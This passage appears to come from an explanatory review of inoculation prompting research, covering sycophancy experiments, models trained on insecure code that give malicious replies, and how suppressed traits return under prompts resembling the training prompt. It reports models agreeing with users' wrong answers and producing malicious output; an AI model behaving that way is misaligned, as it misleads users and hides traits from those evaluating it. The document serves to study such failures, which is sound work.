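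Neither group tried this on answer order. The formula suggests that adding "Give the answer first" to the prompts of useful answer-first examples could let a developer train on them without making a model answer first by default. It is less clear whether the method would also work for admitting doubt, because that requires a judgement about each question.

In experiments on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, a model's tone was easier to change than its judgement, as with hedging. Wichers and colleagues trained a small model on conversations in which it praised users and confirmed their correct solutions. Asking for praise in the training prompts made the model praise users less, but it still agreed with their wrong answers. Telling the model that the user's solution was correct worked better. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that on a test designed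 to rule out shortcuts, inoculation rarely led a model to reject the false claim and give the right answer.

Inoculation doesn't erase a trait, either. Tan and colleagues studied models that sometimes gave malicious replies to unrelated questions because they had been trained on insecure code. Inoculation nearly eliminated those replies under ordinary prompts, but even a harmless system prompt such as "You write secure code" could bring them back. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) found that a prompt's wording only partly predicts whether it will bring back a trait. A better predictor was whether the prompt produced internal activity similar to the training prompt's.

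Using ordinary prompts on a few of the examples may help. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) kept the request for the unwanted trait on most training examples but used other prompts for a "clean" 5%. On average, models showed less of the trait when the prompts for that 5% varied than when one neutral prompt was repeated. For a poetic writing style, repeating the neutral prompt did worse than putting the request on every example.

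Part of the apparent success of inoculation may come from the change of prompt itself. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that training with any fixed prompt, even an arbitrary one, can tie what a model learns to that prompt, so that the model shows both wanted and unwanted traits less often without it. Rephrasing the training prompt across examples reduced this effect. A low rate of a trait under a new prompt may therefore mean only that the researchers have removed the cue, and the trait may return when a user writes something similar to the training prompt.
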